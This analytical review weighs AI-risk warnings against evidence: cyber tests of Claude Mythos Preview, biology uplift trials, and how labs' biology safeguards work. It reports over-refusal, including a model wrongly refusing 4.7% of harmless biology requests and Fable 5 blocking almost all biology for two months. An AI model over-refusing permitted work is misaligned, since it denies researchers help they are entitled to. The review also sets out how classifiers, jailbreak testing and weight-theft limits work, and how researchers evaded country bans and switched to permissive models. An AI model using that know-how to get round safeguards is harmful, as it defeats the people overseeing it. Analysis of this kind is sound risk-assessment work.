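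The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given its partners a lot of free computing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much computing. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software that many programs use to transfer data, had already run several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw, and the lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

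Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype", and that making them widely available would probably force everyone to fix software much faster. The model's advantage in finding flaws seemed to come mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

The British government's AI Security Institute had also tested the model. According to its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to complete a simulated attack on a company's network, a task that would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. It failed on a second simulated network, but Epoch AI cites a later result in which it completed that one in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed. No one was defending the networks, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a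 well-protected company.

In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus called the model only incrementally better than its predecessors and felt that "we were played", but he accepted that the demonstration showed a need for better regulation and security. "Incrementally better" is hard to reconcile with a seven-month jump in exploiting flaws, but it may be about right for finding them. Rob Wiblin, responding in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* to criticism that his video about the model was too alarmist, put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at 50/50.

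### The charge that warnings are marketing

A company that warns that its product is dangerously powerful also promotes it. People suspected that the GPT-2 warning in 2019 was a publicity stunt, and Marcus noted that Anthropic's valuation rose after the Mythos announcement. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), but The Decoder quotes him as saying that such warnings are "a great way to build buzz".

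Anthropic argues in its defence that the restriction cost it money. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in October that the company had held Mythos back for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. The four months presumably include time before the announcement. The delay and the refusals are some evidence of sincerity, but the account is Anthropic's own, and a restricted launch can also build demand. Partners were to pay for the model once their free use ran out.

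Private doubts are harder to explain as marketing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a November report by the news site Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable unreleased models could be released safely. Axios based the report on more than two dozen sources. These doubts were not entirely private, since the sources were talking to a journalist. Sincere people can also still be wrong, as some Y2K managers were.

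The charge can also be made against reassurances, so calling a statement marketing doesn't help readers decide whether to believe it. Marcus told Fortune that OpenAI's 2025 post, which played down the company's earlier caution, felt like "marketing" as well. Warnings and reassurances could both be marketing, since AI companies profit from seeming powerful and from releasing products quickly.

A hypothetical example shows how much a commercial motive should matter. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that its maker would issue a warning 90% of the time if it were and 60% of the time if it weren't. A warning should then raise the observer's estimate only to 27%. If an independent test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones then came back positive, the estimate would rise to 75%. If the company had said nothing and the observer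 had drawn no conclusion from its silence, the same test result would have raised the estimate to 67%, so it hardly matters whether people trust the company once there is a good test.

### How far GPT-2 is a guide to Mythos

GPT-2 is weak evidence against the claim that Mythos Preview was unusually good at exploiting software. The two models had different abilities and came from different companies, and outsiders could measure what Mythos Preview did. The shared authors are at most a reason to check Anthropic's claims, as Epoch AI and the British government did.

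A sceptic could reply that GPT-2 also did well in tests, where readers found its articles credible and researchers got it to write propaganda, yet no wave of misuse appeared. An ability leads to harm only if people want to use it and could not easily do the same thing without it. In 2019 anyone who wanted fake news could already write it by hand, so GPT-2 removed no major obstacle.

Hacking is different on both counts. There are plenty of willing attackers, and Anthropic cites a rough estimate that cybercrime already costs the world around $500 billion a year. Developing exploits has also required skills that few people have. A model that supplies those skills is much more likely to do damage than one that writes passable news stories. The amount of damage depends on how quickly defenders repair their systems, which a test on an undefended network does not measure. After GPT-2, it is still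 reasonable to allow for some exaggeration in Anthropic's prediction that the consequences "could be severe".

Warnings about AI and biology are harder to check than warnings about AI and cyberattacks. Testers can run a whole cyberattack on a simulated network to see whether it works, but nobody can safely do the same with a biological weapon.

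## What trials of AI help in biology have measured

Researchers have to use substitutes for dangerous biology when they measure how much AI models help with it. Some give people harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. Others ask people to write plans or answer difficult questions, then grade the responses. In a typical uplift trial, one group can use AI models and the internet while a control group can use only the internet. The uplift is how much better the group with AI does.

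Trials of laboratory work have found little uplift from AI, although the models they tested are now more than a year old. In several trials of work at a computer, people with AI did much better than people without it, so the common summary that trials find little uplift is wrong for that kind of work.

The summary is probably based partly on two early studies. In January 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, reported on small teams that had planned imaginary biological attacks. Experts judged the plans about equally workable whether or not the teams had used AI. OpenAI then tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With GPT-4, the biologists' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students' answers 0.25 points higher, but either gain could have been due to chance. These results are weak evidence about current models, which are far more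 capable.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Both early studies tested written work. Public trials of hands-on work were rare before 2025 and had involved ten people or fewer. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a much larger one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial in detail.

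Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological subjects. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use AI. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

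The trial had five tasks. The three "core" tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that cannot copy itself. Together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small amounts of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

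| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

The percentages for single tasks come from Active Site's own summary. Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as their main measure, because someone who fails any one of them cannot make a virus. The AI group did slightly worse than the other group on that measure. If AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well relative to the other group about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

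But only nine people finished all three tasks, so one or two participants could have changed which group did better. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them.

After the trial had ended, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model to learn more from the data. They estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes no effect and even a lower chance of success with AI, but they estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helped.

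The clearest sign of help was in growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner, and among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without (P = 0.025). Among all participants, the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059), even on a lenient test that looked only for an advantage from AI. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. These are not 21 separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Overall, AI probably helped these novices a little.

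### What the experts got wrong

Before the results came in, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Luca Righetti of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was a senior author of the trial. He writes that the result surprised most of them, and that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

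The forecasters clearly overestimated the gap between novices' success rates with and without AI. They expected 27% to succeed with AI and 12% without, a gap of 15 percentage points, but a standard calculation from the trial's numbers suggests that any gap above about seven points is unlikely. They may not have been wrong about how much AI helps in relative terms. Their forecast implied that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, which is within the interval from the combined analysis. Much of their error was in expecting too many novices to succeed, with or without AI. The lower success rates are still a good reason to worry less about novices, but they don't show that the models were useless.

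Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group came to think the models were less helpful, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Those who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. However, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, so some of them could probably have got more help from the models.

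A trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had a similar aim but was far too small to measure the effect. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, had ten employees with no laboratory experience try to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five of them had OpenAI's o1 model. Three people with AI and one without it finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. A chemical test confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without.

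The Los Alamos staff also helped anybody who got stuck, so the control group had help beyond the internet. The study was a pilot, and its most useful results were about how to run such trials. An earlier version of the model, which could see and speak, repeatedly told people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The researchers concluded that future trials should focus on where and how AI helps, since few will be large enough to measure the total effect precisely.

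### Larger gains at a computer

The results were very different for biology problems that didn't require laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. They gave 57 novices questions and computing problems from eight tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had taken four of the tests without AI, and the novices with AI outscored them on three.

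The comparison with experts was uneven, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Some of the test answers were also available online, though the researchers asked participants not to look at them. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a fourfold difference between two groups of novices. The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so the novices were sometimes ignoring good answers or making them worse.

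The UK government's AI Security Institute found something similar when people wrote laboratory instructions. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this is different from being 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% of the AI group, or 2.7 times the success rate. The figure of 4.16 is probably a ratio of odds too, because the biggest improvement Zhang and colleagues describe on any single test was about fourfold, and an average cannot be higher than that.

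So the difference between the two kinds of trial is smaller than a comparison of 4.16 with 1.4 suggests, but it is still large. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. This is weak evidence that the AI caused their success, because the institute has not given figures and people who persist with an experiment will also tend to ask more questions.

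### Experts with newer models

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises a 2025 trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group used only basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in Anthropic's trials as notable but point out that the groups were small.

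Anthropic ran trials with Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, for its system card, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks. Biologists with doctorates, none of whom specialised in weapons or defence, had 16 working hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, mistakes that would each ruin the whole procedure.

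| Group | People | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview also wrote significantly better procedures than six who had only the internet. But none of the procedures was complete, and the best had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 critical failures as notable. The older Opus 4.5 did better than Opus 4.6, possibly because its users could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Differences of about a point between models may therefore not mean much.

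It is hard to know how much such an improvement matters. A procedure with four fatal mistakes still fails, as one with seven would, so the better plan would not have produced a virus by itself. But it could greatly help someone skilled enough to find and correct the remaining mistakes. Anthropic also warns that experts would find even a perfect written procedure difficult to carry out.

In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan the creation of a catastrophic biological agent. The graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to work, and they considered the results about as good as those from earlier models. When a participant proposed an idea that could not work, the model sometimes developed it in detail without pointing out the flaw. Experts who questioned the model separately found the same weakness, and one said the model suggested technical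 solutions that would guarantee failure.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which it judged unable to replace the rare expertise needed for new kinds of weapon. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees, but objects that this conclusion may depend on the opinions of fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic did not say it had asked any outsiders to check it. The review also notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people who have only basic technical training. The reassuring results for new weapons therefore do not rule out a more serious danger from known ones.

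### Bad advice or lack of skill

The Active Site trial used models that companies have since replaced several times. Whether its result still holds depends on why the novices failed. Better models should help if the AI gave them bad advice, but may not help much if the novices failed because they were clumsy or inexperienced.

At first, the results of the DNA task seemed to support the explanation that participants lacked practical skill. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA at a computer before joining them in the laboratory. In the original coding, 60 people in the AI group asked for materials and 56 of them asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. So 44 people appeared to have chosen correctly and then failed at the laboratory work.

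In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans based on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the AI models. It found that many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 33 people were using the right pieces, and four of those were using an unsuitable method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did, so the success rate for the hands-on part was 41%, not 21%.

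The 41% may be too high for the group as a whole, because people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The reanalysis also does not change the trial's overall result, in which about 16% of the AI group and 18% of the internet group completed the DNA task.

It does change what to expect from a trial with better models. Suppose that good advice had led all 60 people to the right pieces and method, and that 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 of the 77 people in the AI group, or 32%, would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. The assumption is generous, but it shows how better advice could have produced a clear uplift among the same novices without any improvement in their manual skill.

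Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025, and that they handle badly written questions better. This is good evidence that the advice has improved, but weaker evidence that novices would now succeed, because they would still have to follow it correctly. Written tests also suggest that models have improved, though the tests are becoming less useful as a measure. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, RAND, 2026) concludes that many older test questions no longer distinguish between models, but that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that experts think are relevant to real risks.

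Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would be the best way to find out. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four leading models while it ran. Righetti wants such trials about twice a year. He thinks the shortage of people who can run them is a bigger obstacle than the cost.

### How hard laboratory skill is to learn

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through experience and find hard to put into words, such as recognising unhealthy cells by eye. Sceptics about AI and biological weapons argue that a chatbot cannot supply it. Their best historical evidence is the Aum Shinrikyo cult's failed biological attacks. The novices' preference for YouTube is also consistent with their argument, since a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

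In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio reply that the term “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, but needs weeks to months to follow a whole procedure reliably, and years of experience to diagnose failures that are not described anywhere. They accept that diagnosing such failures is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse does not require it.

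Their evidence that basic skills are easy to learn includes the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, an international biology competition, every year. These students usually have teammates and supervisors, so they are a poor guide to what one person could do alone. The Active Site trial is better evidence because its novices had neither. In the internet group, 55% grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor. Only 12% produced the harmless virus, even though the laboratory was already equipped and stocked. However, the novices had only eight weeks of half-days, much less time than a determined group could spend.

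Jia and colleagues are probably right about manual skill. Their claim that a dangerous project needs little more than manual skill is harder to accept, and outsiders have little way to check it because detailed evidence would be unsafe to publish. Aum's history does not settle the question either. When the cult released a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax, it made a mistake of knowledge or judgement that good advice might have corrected.

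AI may also reduce the need for manual laboratory skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA successfully. This was one routine procedure, and most people have no access to such a robot, but it shows that a person need not always do the work by hand.

It is less clear how good the models are at expert judgement. The UK AI Security Institute found that every leading model it tested in 2025 was better than human experts at answering questions about experiments that had gone wrong. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) set a harder test, which took 20 real decisions from laboratory records and asked AI agents what experiment to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the grading criteria. The test comes from a company, Gamow Labs, and each agent tried each task only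 once. The agents were much better at interpreting earlier experiments than at choosing the next one, and a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the knowledge they needed. An expert might be able to give that hint when a novice could not, which is one reason to worry about experts as well as beginners. The Active Site trial was not designed to measure the danger from experts.

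### Trials without safeguards and a world with them

What a low result in an uplift trial means depends partly on whether the AI models still had their safeguards when participants used them.

| Trial | Safeguards on the AI models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | On | No significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Reduced for the experts | No significant uplift |
| Hong and colleagues | Safety classifiers off | No significant uplift on the core tasks |
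| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Not stated | Too small to tell |
| UK AI Security Institute, writing procedures | Not stated | Large uplift |
| Zhang and colleagues | On | Large uplift |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Removed | Better plans, but none without serious flaws |

Active Site's participants used models without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers. The models' developers may still have trained them to refuse some requests, but the tasks were harmless, so refusals are unlikely to explain why so few people succeeded.

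A trial without safeguards measures part of the hazard, which is the harm to be expected if nobody takes precautions. Safeguards therefore cannot explain the low results from Active Site or the flawed plans in Anthropic's trials, so the prevention paradox does not apply to them. The results may still be too low for other reasons, such as outdated models, unpractised users or too few participants. They may also be too high as a guide to real attacks, because Active Site supplied a laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to obtain.

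The prevention paradox could partly explain RAND's result, because RAND's teams sometimes had trouble with refusals. It hardly applies to the study by Zhang and colleagues, which found a large uplift with the safeguards on. In that study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted, so the safeguards were not preventing much.

AI models have been widely available for several years without a known mass-casualty biological attack that used them, but this does not by itself show that the danger was imaginary. The prevention paradox can apply here because the public does not normally use the same versions as the people in Anthropic's trials. Claude Fable 5, for example, is a general-use version of a model that Anthropic released with safeguards to block high-risk biology tasks. If such safeguards stopped someone, the public would see no attack, just as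 if nobody had tried.

Even without safeguards, the absence of attacks would be weak evidence that AI adds little danger, because so few people attempt biological attacks. Suppose the chance of a large attack is 1% a year without AI, and that unprotected AI models would double it to 2%. Three years without an attack would then be 94% likely with the unprotected models and 97% likely if AI made no difference. The trials are better evidence for that claim because they at least measured what people could do with AI.

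## The biological safeguards on AI models

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each put their strictest biological safeguards on a new model without having shown that the model needed them. No law required this. They have since extended such safeguards to much more capable models. Most of the burden falls on biologists with harmless questions.

### Acting without proof

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published plan for handling dangerous capabilities, sets capability thresholds for models and the level of protection that each requires. Until May 2025, all of Anthropic's models ran under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which involved training them to refuse dangerous requests and guarding them against opportunistic theft. Anthropic moved to ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. This standard is designed to withstand sophisticated criminals and terrorists, and its added limits on use cover only chemical,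 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required this protection. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) quotes the company as unable to "clearly rule out" that the model could help people acquire knowledge for such weapons. Under the policy, a model needs the higher level of protection unless Anthropic has established that it falls well short of the threshold, so unclear test results lead to more protection. The company also wanted to develop and test the measures before it needed them. It added that it might loosen them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

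OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use a computer by itself. The company rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but had chosen "a precautionary approach". It repeated this wording for GPT-5. One OpenAI researcher said that releasing ChatGPT agent without such protection would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025).

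OpenAI was still taking this approach in September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of whether the model could help a novice with laboratory work. The company based each threshold on how well experts had done.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
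| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because Astra refuses some of these questions, so its raw scores would understate what it knows. Without the adjustment, a safeguard could lower the score that the company uses to decide whether it needs the safeguard, which would be a small example of the prevention paradox. But the adjusted score is an upper limit, since Astra would surely have got some of the refused questions wrong. Astra passed the tacit knowledge test only with the adjustment. OpenAI also suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed have become too easy to be informative, and says that further laboratory trials might change its conclusion. Astra passed none of the four tests for "Critical", the level at which a model could help an expert create a new kind of biological threat.

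Google DeepMind has a comparable policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, which reached version 3.1 in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company now starts to assess and reduce some risks before a model reaches a critical level. ConductAtlas explains that once a model has reached one, staff must write a "safety case" arguing that they have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and a governance body must approve it before general release. When Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it called its estimates of harm from biological and similar weapons "highly uncertain" for lack of data, and used them mainly to decide which dangers to examine first.

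Anthropic's reasons for its biological safeguards have changed as its models have improved. It launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) said tests showed that the model could give a malicious user "significant uplift", a much stronger claim than the company had made about Opus 4. Its next threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), was more cautious. It said Anthropic could no longer rule out that its models could help sophisticated users with dangerous research, and that the company had acted "out of an abundance of caution". The September wording fits the published trials better, since biologists using Mythos Preview wrote better plans that still contained fatal flaws.

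The same report describes Opus 4, in retrospect, as "well below" the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user. But Anthropic designed the 2025 safeguards mostly to keep novices from recreating known weapons, and a model too weak to help an expert might still help a beginner, so the report's assessment is not necessarily an admission that the safeguards were a false alarm.

### The rules for the 2026 models

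Both companies now offer the public a restricted version of their best models and give vetted organisations more freedom.

| Model | Who can use it | Biology that could help or harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | The public | A weaker model, Opus 5, answers many of the questions |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations | Looser limits, with monitoring |
| GPT-6 Astra | The public | Refuses or blocks the riskier requests |
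| GPT-6 Astra with trusted access | Vetted organisations | Allows some of these, but not the most dangerous |

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate GPT-Rosalind line for frontier life-sciences research. OpenAI offered its life-sciences models only to selected business customers when it launched them in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

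### How the safeguards work

Someone who asks GPT-6 Astra why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing is seeking a kind of help that OpenAI lists as restricted for ordinary users. The model's training should lead it to refuse or to give only a harmless part of the answer. A fast classifier also checks whether the conversation concerns biology. If it does, a slower model compares the answer with a list of dangerous topics and can block it. In higher-risk settings, a further classifier monitors patterns inside the model as it writes and can pause the answer while another check runs.

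If the person keeps trying, OpenAI may review, restrict or ban the account. The company worries less about a single answer getting through than about steady access, because it expects an attacker to need tailored help at many stages.

Anthropic's classifiers also work alongside the model. They check files and search results as well as the user's question, so a document can trigger one even if the question is harmless. When that happens on Fable, the user normally sees a notice and gets an answer from Opus 5. Anthropic concentrates on stopping "universal jailbreaks", tricks that defeat the safeguards on most questions in a subject, and does not try to hide individual facts that anyone can look up.

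None of this would help if someone stole the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because the thief could run the model without any filters. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard includes more than 100 security controls. One requires two people to approve access to the weights, and another limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. Because the weights are so large, the limit gives security staff time to notice a theft. At one megabyte a second, for example, a terabyte would take more than 11 days to copy.

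The filters are far from perfect. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind several of the uplift studies, tested Astra with requests it thought a model should refuse. Astra refused 82.9% of them, up from 66.2% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered the rest, about one in six, though SecureBio has cautioned that such answers vary widely in risk. Four private companies also searched for jailbreaks before the launch, and none found one serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

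### What the safeguards cost

SecureBio also sent Astra harmless biology requests. The model wrongly refused 4.7% of them, compared with 1% for its predecessor.

Because dangerous requests are rare, even a small error rate means nearly all the requests the safeguards block are harmless. Suppose ten in every 100,000 biology requests are dangerous. At the rates SecureBio measured, the safeguards would block about eight of the ten, along with some 4,700 harmless requests. The true number of harmless requests blocked is probably lower, since such tests tend to use borderline questions. OpenAI measured a wrongful refusal rate of about 2% in its own tests.

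For two months, Anthropic blocked Fable 5 users from almost everything to do with biology, including questions about symptoms and laboratory results. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Most of what it had blocked was therefore material it later decided to allow. Anthropic had expected this, and argued that the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months. Users also pay for some of the mistakes. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the company charges for biology requests blocked before any answer appears, to discourage organised attacks on the safeguards, and charges separately for the weaker model's reply.

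Professional researchers still cannot rely on Fable for virology, toxicology or drug design. Outside those subjects, the safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly. On a test of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. Neither company has published an estimate of how much medical research the refusals have delayed.

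Trusted access reduces this burden for those who can get it. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some well-intentioned researchers. It reduces that friction for selected institutions that have service agreements with it and meet its safety requirements. Applicants have to explain who they are and what they want to do. Anthropic normally requires customers using its Mythos models to let it keep their data for 30 days, which may be awkward for a company with secret research. In *Expanding support for scientists*, from August 2026, Anthropic opened a scheme to heads of academic and nonprofit laboratories but kept biologists and chemists on its Opus models. At that point it had only just begun enrolling people in a programme, arranged with the US government, to give life scientists access to Mythos. A small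 laboratory without a legal department will probably find all this harder than a large drug company.

The computing needed to run these safeguards has fallen quickly. In January 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that an early version of its classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. A year later, the company reported a design that added about 1%.

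OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated testing for jailbreaks in Astra, which covered both biology and hacking, used 200,000 hours on a standard AI chip. At a rental price of $1 to $2 an hour, that would cost $200,000 to $400,000. The estimate leaves out the computing used by the models that carried out the attacks, so the real cost was higher, though still small for a company of OpenAI's size.

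Staff costs are harder to estimate. Specialists have to write the rules, check borderline examples, investigate suspicious accounts and vet applicants, and much of that work grows with the number of users.

### Five disrupted cases

Anthropic's September report covers misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the cases concern biology.

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that could make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and escape the immune system. They appeared to be civilians, but a military institute was going to do the work. Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. In a third case, someone spent roughly an hour using Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application about the family of viruses that includes smallpox.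 The other two researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mostly for medical purposes.

All of them had got around Anthropic's ban on using its models in their countries. They were working scientists, and the company does not claim that they meant harm. Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that research groups with links to hostile states are trying to use its models while evading its controls, not as a sign that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer.

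These are real attempts to get restricted help, but there is no good reason to count them as averted attacks, because nobody has shown that there was a plot. In the 1994 Air France hijacking, by contrast, the hijackers had a plot and commandos ended it. Anthropic also judged that Claude's help with the bird flu work was limited and mostly clerical, so it is doubtful that Claude contributed much.

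The bans did not stop the research either. The operator of the service behind the chikungunya request was back within days, and Claude helped edit the results. Closing the researchers' accounts would not have prevented an attack if they had been planning one.

The cases are also poor evidence about novices, the classifiers' main targets. Anthropic chose its most notable cases for the report, and a beginner who gave up after a few refusals would be unlikely to be among them. The absence of novices therefore doesn't show that none tried, or that the safeguards stopped any who did.

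There is better evidence that the safeguards change what people do. The bird flu researcher could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked such work. The service behind the chikungunya request began using other companies' more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse. One company's refusals can therefore lead a determined user to a competitor, so the protection depends partly on how strict other companies are.

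The classifiers hardly interfered with the smallpox-family application or the toxin research. Anthropic had designed them to catch work on known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and this work could just as easily have led to a medicine. Anthropic concluded that no filter can reliably infer a scientist's intentions from a technical question, and that it will have to check who is asking. When it reviewed 30 days of use linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

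### What the law requires

Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent both came out before the European Union's rules for advanced AI models began to apply in August 2025. The United States had no binding rules for such models either, as the blog post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out in May 2025. As of December 2026, the legal position is more mixed.

| Rule | Status | What it asks of developers |
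|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Test the most capable models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and secure the models |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Follow a detailed method of complying with the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as California, with faster reporting |
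| White House accord | Voluntary | Set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors |

None of these rules requires a company to install a biology classifier or refuse questions about viruses. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it requires developers whose models pose a "systemic" risk to assess and reduce that risk. The code of practice lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks to consider. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code. Meta refused, but it still has to comply with the Act. A company that removed all biological safeguards from a very capable model would probably break European law, though it can largely choose which safeguards to use.

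California's law requires large developers to write their own safety plans, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of those plans. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. The law's future is uncertain because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

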